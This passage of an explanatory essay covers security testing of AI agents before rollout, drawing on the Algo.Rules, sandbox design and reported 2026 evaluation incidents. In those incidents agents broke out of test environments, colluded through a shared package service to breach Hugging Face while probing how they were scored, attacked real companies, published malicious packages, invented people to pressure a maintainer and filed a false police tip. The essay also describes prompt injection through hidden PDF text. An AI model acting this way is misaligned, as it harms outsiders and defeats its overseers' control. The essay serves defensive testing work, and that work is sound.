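# Security testing of algorithmic systems before rollout, and the duty not to deploy untested ones

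## The rule and the terms it uses

Security testing before rollout means attacking software in a closed setting, before anyone relies on it, to learn whether outsiders can make it misbehave. Codes of ethics, and more recently laws, require such tests for software that makes or prepares decisions about people. One of the shortest statements of this requirement is rule 4 of the *Algo.Rules* (2019), a German catalogue of nine rules for designing such software. Its headline is: "The security of an algorithmic system must be tested before and during its implementation." The first two of the four explanatory sentences that follow require the system and its data to withstand attacks, access and manipulation, and security to be part of the architecture from the start. The third states the duty itself: "The system must be tested in a protected environment prior to implementation." The fourth calls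 for documentation of the security precautions.

The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private German foundation, started the project and commissioned the think tank iRights.Lab to run it. Work began with a workshop in May 2018. The organisers consulted 40 experts that summer, opened the draft to public comment online at the end of the year, and presented the finished rules at a press conference in March 2019. Almost 500 people took part, according to the project's website, *Rules for the Design of Algorithmic Systems*.

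The Algo.Rules are not binding. Their issuers describe them on the website as "an offer to the public". AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020), a directory kept by a non-profit that studies automated decisions, lists them as a "recommendation". AlgorithmWatch uses that label for guidelines that address other actors or demand things the issuer cannot carry out itself. A recommendation is weaker than a "voluntary commitment", which an organisation agrees to follow. Only a few of the 173 guidelines in the directory had any mechanism for oversight or enforcement.

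A contract can still make a recommendation binding. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Handreichung für die digitale Verwaltung* (2020), a handbook for public offices by Michael Puntschuh and Lajla Fetic, advises officials to write the requirements into their tenders and framework agreements. One of its sample clauses requires an outside firm to test the system's security before use. Some legislatures have since made prior testing a legal requirement.

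The rules cover only systems with a significant direct or indirect effect on people's lives or on society, which, according to the website, excludes pocket calculators. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Praxisleitfaden zu den Algo.Rules* (2020), a guide for developers, gives systems that help allocate money, goods, opportunities or freedoms as typical cases. It contrasts automated cooling, which needs little scrutiny, with software that diagnoses disease in hospitals. Planners are supposed to estimate a system's effects before designing it, and the greater the estimated effects, the more care the rules require.

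### From algorithm to agent

An algorithm is a precise set of instructions for solving a defined problem. The *Algo.Rules* define an algorithmic system as software that uses one or more algorithms to collect and analyse data and draw conclusions from them. Programmers may write the system's decision rules by hand ("refuse if income exceeds the threshold"), or the system may use machine learning. In machine learning, developers supply many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the software's internal numbers until its outputs fit them. Nobody writes down the resulting decision rule, and often nobody can determine it afterwards. This is one reason testing matters more for learned systems than for hand-written ones, whose rules an auditor can at least inspect.

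Training produces a model, a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. To be useful, the model needs a source of inputs, software that uses its outputs, limits on what that software may do, and people who act on the results. The system is the model together with all of these, and the Algo.Rules explicitly include the human setting, such as the way a clerk interprets a score. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's guide for developers acknowledges that it is hard to define where this setting ends, and suggests working backwards from the decision and counting whatever influences it as part of the system. The distinction between model and system matters for security because two offices can build on the same model and run very different risks if one lets it send money and the other lets it draft letters.

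The rules were written when few public offices had heard of language models. A language model is a machine-learning model trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Developers turn one into an agent by connecting it to tools. The model reads a task and produces a command, ordinary software carries out the command and returns the outcome to the model as text, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. An agent therefore takes actions as well as drawing conclusions. The definition in the Algo.Rules mentions only conclusions, but it would be strange to exempt software that makes a payment when software that only recommends one is covered.

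Suppose that a town's benefits office runs such an agent. The agent reads application forms, uploaded documents such as payslips, tenancy agreements and doctors' letters, and the office's own case files. It can ask an applicant for a missing document, add a note to a file, and approve one-off payments of up to 200 euros without a caseworker's review, for example for a broken refrigerator. Larger claims go to a caseworker with the agent's summary. Several kinds of people might want to manipulate the agent. An applicant may want a 200-euro payment they aren't entitled to. A fraud ring may want to use a hundred borrowed identities to collect 20,000 euros in such payments. Someone else may want to get a former partner's new address from the case files. An employee of the supplier could also tamper with the software before the office receives it.

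The rules clearly cover this agent. It allocates money, and the project's website lists automatic processing of social welfare applications among the most hotly debated public-sector uses of such systems.

### Security and reliability

Engineers distinguish the agent's reliability, which concerns failures that happen by chance, from its security, which concerns failures that somebody causes on purpose. Rule 4 blurs the two a little. Its English text uses "reliability and robustness" with respect to attacks, and the German heading uses *Sicherheit*, which covers both safety from accidents and security from enemies. The drafters almost certainly had an adversary in mind, since the list that follows names attacks, access and manipulation.

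Reliability and security need different tests. Suppose a certain smudge on a scanned payslip makes the agent read the income as zero, and one payslip in 10,000 has it. A reliability test on a random sample of past applications would probably miss the smudge, and the office could accept that, since it would expect only about one wrong reading in every 10,000 applications. But an applicant who discovers the smudge can print it on every payslip they submit and tell their friends. The error rate among those applications then rises to nearly 100%, although the software hasn't changed. A low average error rate is therefore good evidence of reliability but weak evidence of security, so security testers have to search deliberately for inputs like this smudge.

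### From "test first" to "do not use untested"

Rule 4 requires a test before use, so using an untested system breaches the rule even though no sentence explicitly forbids it. An office that has not tested its system can comply only by testing it now or leaving it switched off. The duty to test depends on use, so an office that buys an agent but never uses it does not have to test it.

Rule 7, on human control, ends with an explicit ban, saying that people should not use a system if they cannot guarantee that they will stay in control of it. (The German is firmer, *ist zu verzichten*, roughly "is to be forgone".) Rule 4 has no such ban, which could mean that the drafters intended something milder there. A simpler explanation is that rule 7 needs a fallback because some systems may be beyond human control however hard people try, whereas a missing test can be run.

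A more serious gap is that the sentence on testing, taken alone, requires a test but not a passing result. The benefits office could attack its own agent in a protected environment, see it pay out on forged documents, roll it out the next morning, and still comply with that sentence. It would then breach another sentence, under which robustness against attack "must be guaranteed", but nobody can give that guarantee. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's guide for developers, security can never be ensured completely and is a continuing process of checking, repairing faults and updating standards. The rule therefore sets no achievable pass mark, and an office would have to find one elsewhere.

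### What the wording leaves open

The missing pass mark is part of a larger uncertainty about how much testing is enough. The developers' guide offers a sliding scale based mainly on the severity of the possible harm and how much people depend on the system. Its checklist also covers how many people the system affects, whether a human reviews its output and whether anyone can reverse a wrong decision. For the benefits agent, some of these factors call for less testing and others for more. A wrongly approved 200 euros is a small and perhaps recoverable loss, but no human reviews the payment, and an address given to a violent former partner cannot be taken back. The scale ranks systems but does not set how many attacks to try or what failure rate to accept. Puntschuh and Fetic's sample requirements come closer to something an office could check. They require the system to match the current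 state of the art and meet the baseline protection standard of the BSI, Germany's federal office for information security. That standard covers computer systems in general and was not written for agents.

The rules also do not define a protected environment. The guide gives one example, a simulation, and its reading list includes an article on "boxing", which means examining a learning system while keeping it contained. A copy of the agent on an isolated machine, tested on made-up applicants, would surely qualify. It is less clear whether a copy would qualify if it reads real case files but cannot make payments, or if it has a live connection to the payment system with the limit set to zero.

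Rule 4 also leaves "manipulation" undefined. It lists the word alongside attacks and access, and applies all three to both the system and its underlying data. The guide adds that learning systems bring a new danger, tampering during training. It is still unclear whether manipulation includes ordinary deception by applicants. An applicant who overstates their rent deceives the office whether a clerk or an agent reads the form. Hiding a line of text in a PDF that tells the agent to approve the claim would be pointless with a clerk, and is manipulation of the system on any reading. If overstating rent also counts, the office's security test has to cover ordinary benefit fraud and becomes much larger.

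When the duty falls due depends on the translation. In English, "implementation" of software often means writing the code or installing it, and nobody can test a system before writing it. The German text of the *Algo.Rules* uses *Einsatz*, which means putting to use and is close to what engineers call rollout, release or deployment. The two headlines also differ on what must happen afterwards. The English one requires testing during implementation, while the German one requires that security be continuously ensured, and testing is only one way to do that. *Einsatz* is also imprecise. In Puntschuh and Fetic's handbook, the phase of that name starts with connecting the system to the office's computers, then allows for a trial period in which staff see the system's results but do not yet base decisions on them. This trial is both part of the use phase and a way of testing. An office that runs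 its first security test during the trial could therefore argue that it tested before use, and a critic could disagree.

Finally, "must be tested" does not specify who has to do the testing. The rules address everyone with a significant influence on a system, including researchers, data collectors, executives, programmers, the staff who use it and whoever commissioned it. The handbook distinguishes eleven roles. Rule 2 requires that responsibility be clearly assigned to a person or organisation, but leaves the assignment to those involved. In the benefits case, at least three parties could each say that testing was the others' job. The company that trained the language model knows the model best but does not know about the 200-euro limit. The supplier that built the agent knows its tools. The office knows its applicants and files, but probably cannot examine the model.

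Governments now do some of the testing at the top of this chain. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test the most advanced models. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and is the federal body responsible for evaluating such models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of the literature uses the older abbreviation. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, that the center had a budget of 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its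 research. Even a well-funded institute would spare the benefits office little testing. It could report how a model behaves under attack, but the payment limit, the case files and the upload form belong to the office's own system, which somebody would still have to test.

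## What makes a test environment protected

The most useful reading of "protected environment" in rule 4 is that nothing in the test can reach real people, data or systems, and that outsiders cannot interfere with the test. If a tester gets the benefits agent to approve a forged claim, the office should lose no money. A supplier that wants the contract should not be able to swap in a better-behaved agent on the day of the test.

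*AI Sandboxes*, by three researchers at Fujitsu (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026), defines an "AI sandbox" more fully, as a controlled environment for testing an AI system at limited risk, with explicit means of isolating the system, observing it, stopping it and preserving the evidence. Engineers usually use "sandbox" more narrowly, for the technical layer that isolates running software. A protected environment needs that layer, but someone must also record what happens, or the test produces no result.

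The Fujitsu definition is broader than rule 4 in one respect, because it also includes supervised trials in the real world. A wrong decision in such a trial still affects a real applicant, so even a careful trial may not be protected.

### The eight parts

Singh and colleagues divide the environment into eight parts, which they write as S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). Their example is a warehouse robot on a test stand, where a safety relay trips if the gripper presses too hard. All eight have counterparts in the benefits office.

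The system under test (U) is the agent as the office intends to use it, including the language model, its standing instructions, the software that turns PDFs into text, the tools and the 200-euro limit. If testers paste the text of a payslip straight into the model, they skip the PDF software and don't learn whether it passes white text on a white background to the model, which a caseworker would not see.

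The environment model (E) imitates everything around the agent: invented applicants and case files, an upload form, a mailbox and a payment service. The boundary (B) separates this imitation from the real town. It consists of network rules, account permissions, an isolated machine and a list of people who may change any of these.

The inputs (C) are whatever the testers can vary, such as documents, applicants' replies, case file contents, and faults like a late response from a payment service. Singh and colleagues distinguish the inputs testers could have tried from those they did. If the upload form accepts any file in any language but the testers uploaded 300 German payslips, they have evidence only about those payslips.

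Monitors (M) record what the agent does. They have to capture the effects of its actions as well as its account of them, since an agent might report that it refused a claim when the payment log shows an approval. Interventions (I) stop a run and limit the damage, for example a switch that cuts off the model and a procedure that restores the case files. Singh and colleagues want evidence that such controls work, so the testers should use the switch at least once and record what happens.

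The evidence record (A) contains the versions of the model, instructions and documents, along with the logs, the failed runs and the name of whoever approved the test. Without the version numbers, nobody can tell whether a later result differs because the agent changed or because the test did. Residual risk (R) covers what the controls may fail to stop and what the testers left out, such as an unknown flaw in the isolation software or a file format that nobody tried. An office may be tempted to omit the residual risk because a list of gaps looks bad next to a passed test.

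The record also matters for the second condition, that outsiders cannot interfere. Singh and colleagues count attacks on the test itself among the threats, including tampered components, edited logs and selective reporting. A supplier's employee with write access to the test logs could delete every run in which the agent paid out on a forgery. The office can prevent this by keeping the logs on a machine the supplier cannot alter and having someone other than the supplier write the report.

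### Benchmarks, simulators and other test settings

Several other settings resemble a protected environment, and people often use the names interchangeably. The table applies Singh and colleagues' distinctions to the benefits agent.

| Setting | Version for the benefits agent | What it can show | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: fixed tasks with fixed scoring | 500 sample applications with known correct decisions | How two agents compare on the same tasks | How either agent copes with other tasks, or with an attacker who reacts |
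| Simulator: an artificial world that responds to the system | Software that plays applicants and answers the agent's questions | How the agent behaves over a whole exchange, repeatably and at low risk | Whether real applicants behave like the simulated ones |
| Cyber range: a contained, simulated network for attack exercises | A copy of the office's network, which a hired team attacks | How intruders get in and whether defenders notice | Whether a break-in leads to a wrongful payment, unless the range includes the payment process |
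| Digital twin: a virtual copy linked to the original by data flows | A copy of the case system that receives updates from the real one | How the system behaves in current conditions, and what happened in a past incident | Whether the agent is safe to use |
| Regulatory sandbox: a legal arrangement for trials under an authority's supervision | A pilot that a supervisory authority follows and comments on | Whether the office followed an orderly process, and what the authority learned | Whether the agent withstands attack |

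A digital twin can make security worse. The link that keeps the copy up to date is also a path between the test environment and the real case system, and an attacker may be able to use it. Even if data can flow only from the real system to the copy, the copy still fills up with real applicants' records.

Regulatory sandboxes cause a different confusion, because lawyers and engineers use the word "sandbox" for unrelated things. Legislators, including the EU's in its AI Act, have created supervised schemes called sandboxes, but supervision does not isolate software. Singh and colleagues list mistaking participation for technical validation as the typical failure of these schemes. An office could take part in one for a year without anyone testing its system against an attack such as a malicious PDF.

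Testers can combine these settings, and usually do when they test agents. Singh and colleagues discuss two examples. WebArena gives an agent copies of websites to work on, and ToolSandbox gives it imitation tools that remember earlier actions. If an agent completes most of its tasks in both, Singh and colleagues still rate the support for concluding that it is safe to use with real accounts as "absent". They rate a conclusion no higher than its weakest necessary piece of evidence, and nobody has tested whether the permission controls on real accounts hold. The developer may conclude only that the agent completes such tasks with the tools it had in the test.

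### Isolating tools, host and network

The boundary around a test environment needs the most engineering. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides isolation into three axes, and an environment can be strict on one and lax on another.

Tool isolation limits the commands the model can give. The benefits agent, for example, cannot write and run its own programs, which rules out many attacks. Host isolation stops anything that runs in the test from taking over the host computer. It matters even for an agent with few tools, because a specially built PDF may exploit a flaw in the software that opens it. Network isolation controls what the test can reach over the network, such as the bank, the real case files or the internet.

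For the host, the usual choice is between containers and virtual machines. A container is a group of ordinary processes to which the operating system gives a restricted view of the computer. According to course notes from Rutgers University, the processes get their own file system, process list and network connections, limits on memory and computing time, and only some of an administrator's powers. Containers still share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls access to files and hardware, so an attacker can use a kernel flaw to escape one container and enter others. According to the Rutgers notes, containers are adequate for ordinary services but not, without further layers of protection, for hostile code.

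A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. A small program called a hypervisor sits between the virtual machine and the hardware and handles privileged operations. To escape, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, often in the code that imitates a network card or graphics adapter. This is harder than escaping a container, but it does happen. Virtual machines that share hardware can also leak information, for instance through how long memory access takes. They take tens of seconds to minutes to start, while a container takes seconds or less, and each needs its own security updates. Many operators run containers inside virtual machines to get some of the benefits of both.

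Some newer products use small virtual machines made for agents. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* describes an arrangement in which an agent can start its own containers but cannot see or control those on the host. The agent can open the project folder and anything its user explicitly brings in, but it cannot access the host's other files, processes or passwords.

Strong isolation makes a test environment harder to monitor. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *How we contain Claude across products* that corporate security teams could not use their monitoring software to see inside the virtual machine in which one product ran. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. Testers who choose a virtual machine therefore need to put monitors inside it, or at every point where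 something enters or leaves.

An air-gapped computer has no wired or wireless link to any outside network. This is the strictest form of network isolation, but it doesn't help with the other two axes. A malicious PDF can still take over an air-gapped computer and falsify the test results stored on it. People also have to carry documents in and results out, and each memory stick they use crosses the boundary.

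The isolation a test needs depends on what the testers expect the system to try. The Engineering Playbook that AISI released in June 2026 sets out the principle that containment should match the risk of the work. The benefits agent runs no code of its own, so a container inside a virtual machine would probably be enough. A laboratory that tests whether a model can break out of its isolation needs considerably more.

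### How Inspect divides the work

Inspect is an open-source framework for testing AI models that AISI published in May 2024. The non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research build their tests on it. The model and the program that controls the test both stay outside the sandbox, and the program sends commands into it.

Suppose the testers give the benefits agent a tenancy agreement containing a hidden instruction. The controller sends the task to the model, which returns a request to open the document. The controller passes a command into the sandbox, where the PDF software opens the file and extracts the text, including the hidden line. The text goes back to the controller, which logs it and forwards it to the model. The model may then return a request to approve a payment, and the controller sends that command to the imitation payment service in the sandbox. This continues until the model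 finishes or reaches a limit, and then a scoring program checks whether any simulated money moved.

AISI gives three reasons for this arrangement. Nothing runs in the sandbox unless the controller starts it, testers can change tools and permissions without rebuilding the test, and they can switch to stronger isolation when the risks are higher. The toolkit supports that switch with add-ons for Docker, which runs containers, Kubernetes, which manages large numbers of them, and Proxmox, which runs virtual machines. The separation also helps protect the evidence. If a malicious PDF takes over the sandbox, the attacker still does not have the log or the API key used to pay for the model.

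The controller becomes a target, however, because it reads text from the sandbox and has more authority than anything inside. AISI acknowledges that agents might one day use that text to attack Inspect's own code. Anthropic first ran the entire agent of a desktop product inside a virtual machine, so no program outside had the authority to grant an exception. Because any failure of the virtual machine made the product unusable, Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop outside and kept code execution inside. It considers the loss of security minimal.

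Inspect's protection also depends on how testers write their tools. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of the framework's manual, a tool's own code runs outside the sandbox, next to the controller, and only the work that it explicitly hands over runs inside. If a programmer writes the payment tool as ordinary code that contacts the payment service directly, the container's network block will not stop it, because the code runs outside the container.

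Testers can also remove the network block by accident. Inspect's automatic configuration for Docker cuts the container off from all networks, but a custom configuration, perhaps supplied only to add memory, replaces it completely. Docker's default, which allows outgoing internet connections, then applies without an error message. Before the first attack, testers should try to reach an outside address from inside the container and confirm that the attempt fails.

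Inspect's other defaults are stricter. Each test case gets a fresh sandbox, so one malicious document cannot affect the next case. Containers also cannot write to folders on the host unless the tester overrides this default. With write access, an agent could rewrite the configuration file and give later tests more privileges than the testers intended.

If a command in a Docker sandbox produces more than ten megabytes of output, Inspect by default keeps only the end, so the log may be incomplete without warning. A container image is the stored template from which a container starts. Its name can refer to different software after the publisher updates the image, so testers who want to repeat a test exactly have to specify it by its digital fingerprint.

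### Data, services and keys

The office then has to fill the environment with case files. The safest are synthetic, with invented people, addresses and illnesses. The office can instead mask real files by removing names and account numbers, which preserves the creased scans, contradictory dates and handwritten notes that people tend to forget when they invent files. But masking often fails. Singh and colleagues note that someone can identify a person by combining a masked record with other information. In a small town, a person's rent, street and rare illness may be enough to identify them.

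Synthetic files are usually enough for security tests, because the attacker's documents are artificial anyway. The quirks of real files matter more in reliability tests, which measure how often the agent misreads ordinary payslips. Invented data also make leaks easy to detect. Testers can put a made-up address in one case file, pose as a fictitious former partner to try to get it from the agent, and then search every message and log for it.

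An imitation payment service accepts the same commands and returns the same replies as the real one, but it records payments instead of making them. It should also imitate refusals and delays, since an agent that gets no answer may send the same payment twice. The mailbox needs to be an imitation too, or the agent's requests for missing documents could go to real people.

This settles two cases that the wording of rule 4 leaves open. A copy of the agent that reads real case files but cannot make payments is not in a protected environment, because a successful attack could still expose somebody's address. A copy with a live connection to the payment system and the limit set to zero is not in one either, because only a single setting separates the test from real money, and the connection may accept commands other than payments.

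The environment also shouldn't contain any working password or access key. Anthropic points out that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox that never held them, whether the threat is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. If software won't start without a key, testers can supply a dummy and have a relay outside the sandbox substitute the real one. Singh and colleagues add that keys should stay out of prompts, logs and screenshots, which testers tend to share more freely than passwords.

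### Realism against containment

Each of these substitutions makes the test safer but less like the real office. Some tests need a connection to the outside world, for example to see how an agent handles hostile text on live websites. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that many of the institute's own evaluations need outside services that it does not control. But every open connection gives the agent a way out of the test environment, and in 2026 several tests did affect real systems.

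Removing everything real can also distort the result, because an agent may infer from its surroundings that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in use. AISI points out that removing the details that reveal the test doesn't necessarily help, because an empty environment is also a clue. A simulated benefits office with three case files and no old correspondence, for example, would look artificial. Testers could resolve some of this conflict between realism and containment with more effort, such as by generating 5,000 case files with years of invented letters, without weakening containment.

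The connection to the language model is harder to remove. Suppose the model runs on its developer's servers and the office reaches it over the internet. The office could test on an air-gapped computer, but only by using a different model that fits on that computer. The test would be well contained, but it would test the wrong system, because two models can react quite differently to the same hidden instruction. Here it is better to keep the real model and allow one connection to it.

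The office can keep that connection narrow. Anthropic recommends treating a permitted address as permission to use every function available there, and a model developer's address may offer file storage as well as text generation. If the testers use Inspect, the controller contacts the model from outside the container, so the container needs no network access. If they want to run the supplier's own agent program inside the sandbox, which is closer to real use, they need a relay that forwards text-generation requests to the one model and blocks everything else. They would also need to switch off any web search that the developer offers with the model, since searches run outside the sandbox. With these limits and only invented applicants in the files, a leak through the connection would harm nobody.

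The remaining risk is that later tests may be unreliable. Every attack document passes through the model developer's servers, so the developer could train the next version of the model to resist those particular documents. The office should therefore write new documents for each round.

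## When tests reached the outside world

In 2026 organisations with far more expertise than a benefits office ran tests that affected outsiders. Most of these tests measured how well AI agents can break into computers. In a typical exercise, called capture-the-flag, the tester hides a piece of data (the flag) on a simulated network and tells the agent to retrieve it. Testers often switch off the filters that stop a released model from helping with cyberattacks, to see what the model can do without them. The agent has then been told to attack and has few of the usual safeguards, so the test environment has to provide nearly all the protection.

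An early sign came in April, when Anthropic asked a new model to try to leave its sandbox, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). The model succeeded and emailed the researcher in charge, then exceeded its instructions by posting details of what it had done on public websites. More serious cases followed over the summer. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have published the fullest accounts, but Meta, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also disclosed misbehaviour by their agents, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

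### A sealed boundary that broke

In July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it described the environment as highly isolated. The agents had no direct internet access and could install software packages only through a service that OpenAI hosted. Agents working on separate tasks were also supposed to be unable to communicate with each other.

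All the agents shared a package service that had unknown flaws, and they used it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. OpenAI had assumed that the service would only deliver packages. It had tested the sandbox beforehand and considered it sound, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical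 report. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Most of this was an attempt to cheat. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible by mistake, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. They had worked out what the flags were, but expected the scoring program to reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how a flag was obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

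Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and it took another day to connect the alarm to the intrusion. There had been earlier signs. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. In early July the agents overloaded the package service until it failed. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The monitoring had partly worked, but the leaders who handled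 the July outage did not know what the message board meant.

### A boundary that was open by mistake

The firm Irregular builds security tests for AI developers. Its capture-the-flag exercises for Anthropic were supposed to run without internet access, and the models were told in their prompts that they had none. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online, so the models could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment. Neither company knew this, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

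In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to selected partners, published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one firm's application, then stopped when it concluded that the firm was real.

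OpenAI's models had the same problem. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of them had broken into a real website during an Irregular exercise because the site had the same address as the fictional target. The benefits office could easily make a similar mistake by inventing a landlord whose email address belongs to a real person. It should check its invented names and addresses against real ones, even if it believes the test mailbox cannot send anything.

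A fourth Anthropic case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. It then tried eight times to quit, but another configuration error prevented it, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. Looking for another way to finish, it broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

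Nobody noticed any of these cases at the time. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, and within a day found the first three among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything either. The January case surfaced only in August, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report incidents begin only when a company knows about them, and that few developers could afford a search on this scale.

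### A boundary left open on purpose

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on simulated networks. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker, and it assumed they would use it only for those purposes. Virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's own systems, and this separation held. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

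In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5's actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

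The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and the institute stopped every run within about an hour. This was much faster than in the other cases, although monitoring designed for the exercise could have caught the behaviour sooner.

No model escaped its sandbox, as AISI emphasises, but the agents could reach real people. The sandbox therefore protected only AISI, and the environment wasn't protected in the sense of rule 4.

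Anthropic's report of 9 October covers less dramatic tests, many of which were ordinary tasks on live websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that developers commonly compare models on web-search benchmarks that use the live internet by default. The safeguards were mostly instructions and restrictions on the models' tools, and the testers relied on a model to stop when it could not finish a task within those limits. Several models instead looked for a way around them. One ran commands on a university's server after an analysis tool returned an error. Another submitted a real government form because the practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it.

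On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen pages when it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The tip ended up as spam. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, a delay that the police called "unacceptable".

Anthropic rates these cases as much less serious than the break-ins, but responded to them more broadly. It had already cut off live internet access for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations, and it then extended the ban to all internal evaluations. The ban will last until the company can establish that its safeguards are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

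### The models or the test design

In July Anthropic called the Irregular cases "closer to" an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's disposition to act as its developers intend). The models had been told they were offline, so they arguably had reason to think the real companies were part of the simulation. Some outsiders also focused on how the tests were set up. In SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security firm Black Duck argues that the infrastructure has to enforce what an agent may do, rather than leaving containment to the model's own judgement. The Next Web sees a weakness in the supply chain for evaluations, since one supplier had built all four of Anthropic's.

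Anthropic revised its account on 9 September. It now attributes the models' behaviour to "biased reasoning", or reading the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to "recklessness", a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model mention possible harm more often but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual outputs from the run to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system. The clues were therefore readable, but the model misread them while it had a task to finish. Anthropic concedes that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude said it believed.

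Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model that stopped by itself may have done so by chance, since it carried on in most of the reruns.

In August, AISI reported that in its own incident, errors in some prompts had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but that in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still broke the rules. In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which describes experiments with simulated copies of the exercise. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83%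 of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

This gap is good evidence that the model's conduct mattered, since the other models faced similar conditions. The lower figures are harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested. A replay cannot easily settle this, because it is a simulation and a model may correctly recognize it as one.

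Confusion about what was real explains even less of the OpenAI case. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task and joined it anyway. OpenAI accepts that its models were misaligned, but also blames missing safeguards. When OpenAI later gave a model the standing instructions and surrounding software of its released product, the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100.

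This dispute matters less for the design of a test environment than it seems to. Even in its revised account, Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that an environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. That has to be the standard, because people test a system before they know how it will behave. The models' conduct matters more for the decision whether to deploy, since a model that argues away evidence of harm in a test could do the same in use.

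### What testers changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) sets out practices that the company now asks every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt. Anthropic says it also follows them internally. AISI and OpenAI have announced overlapping measures.

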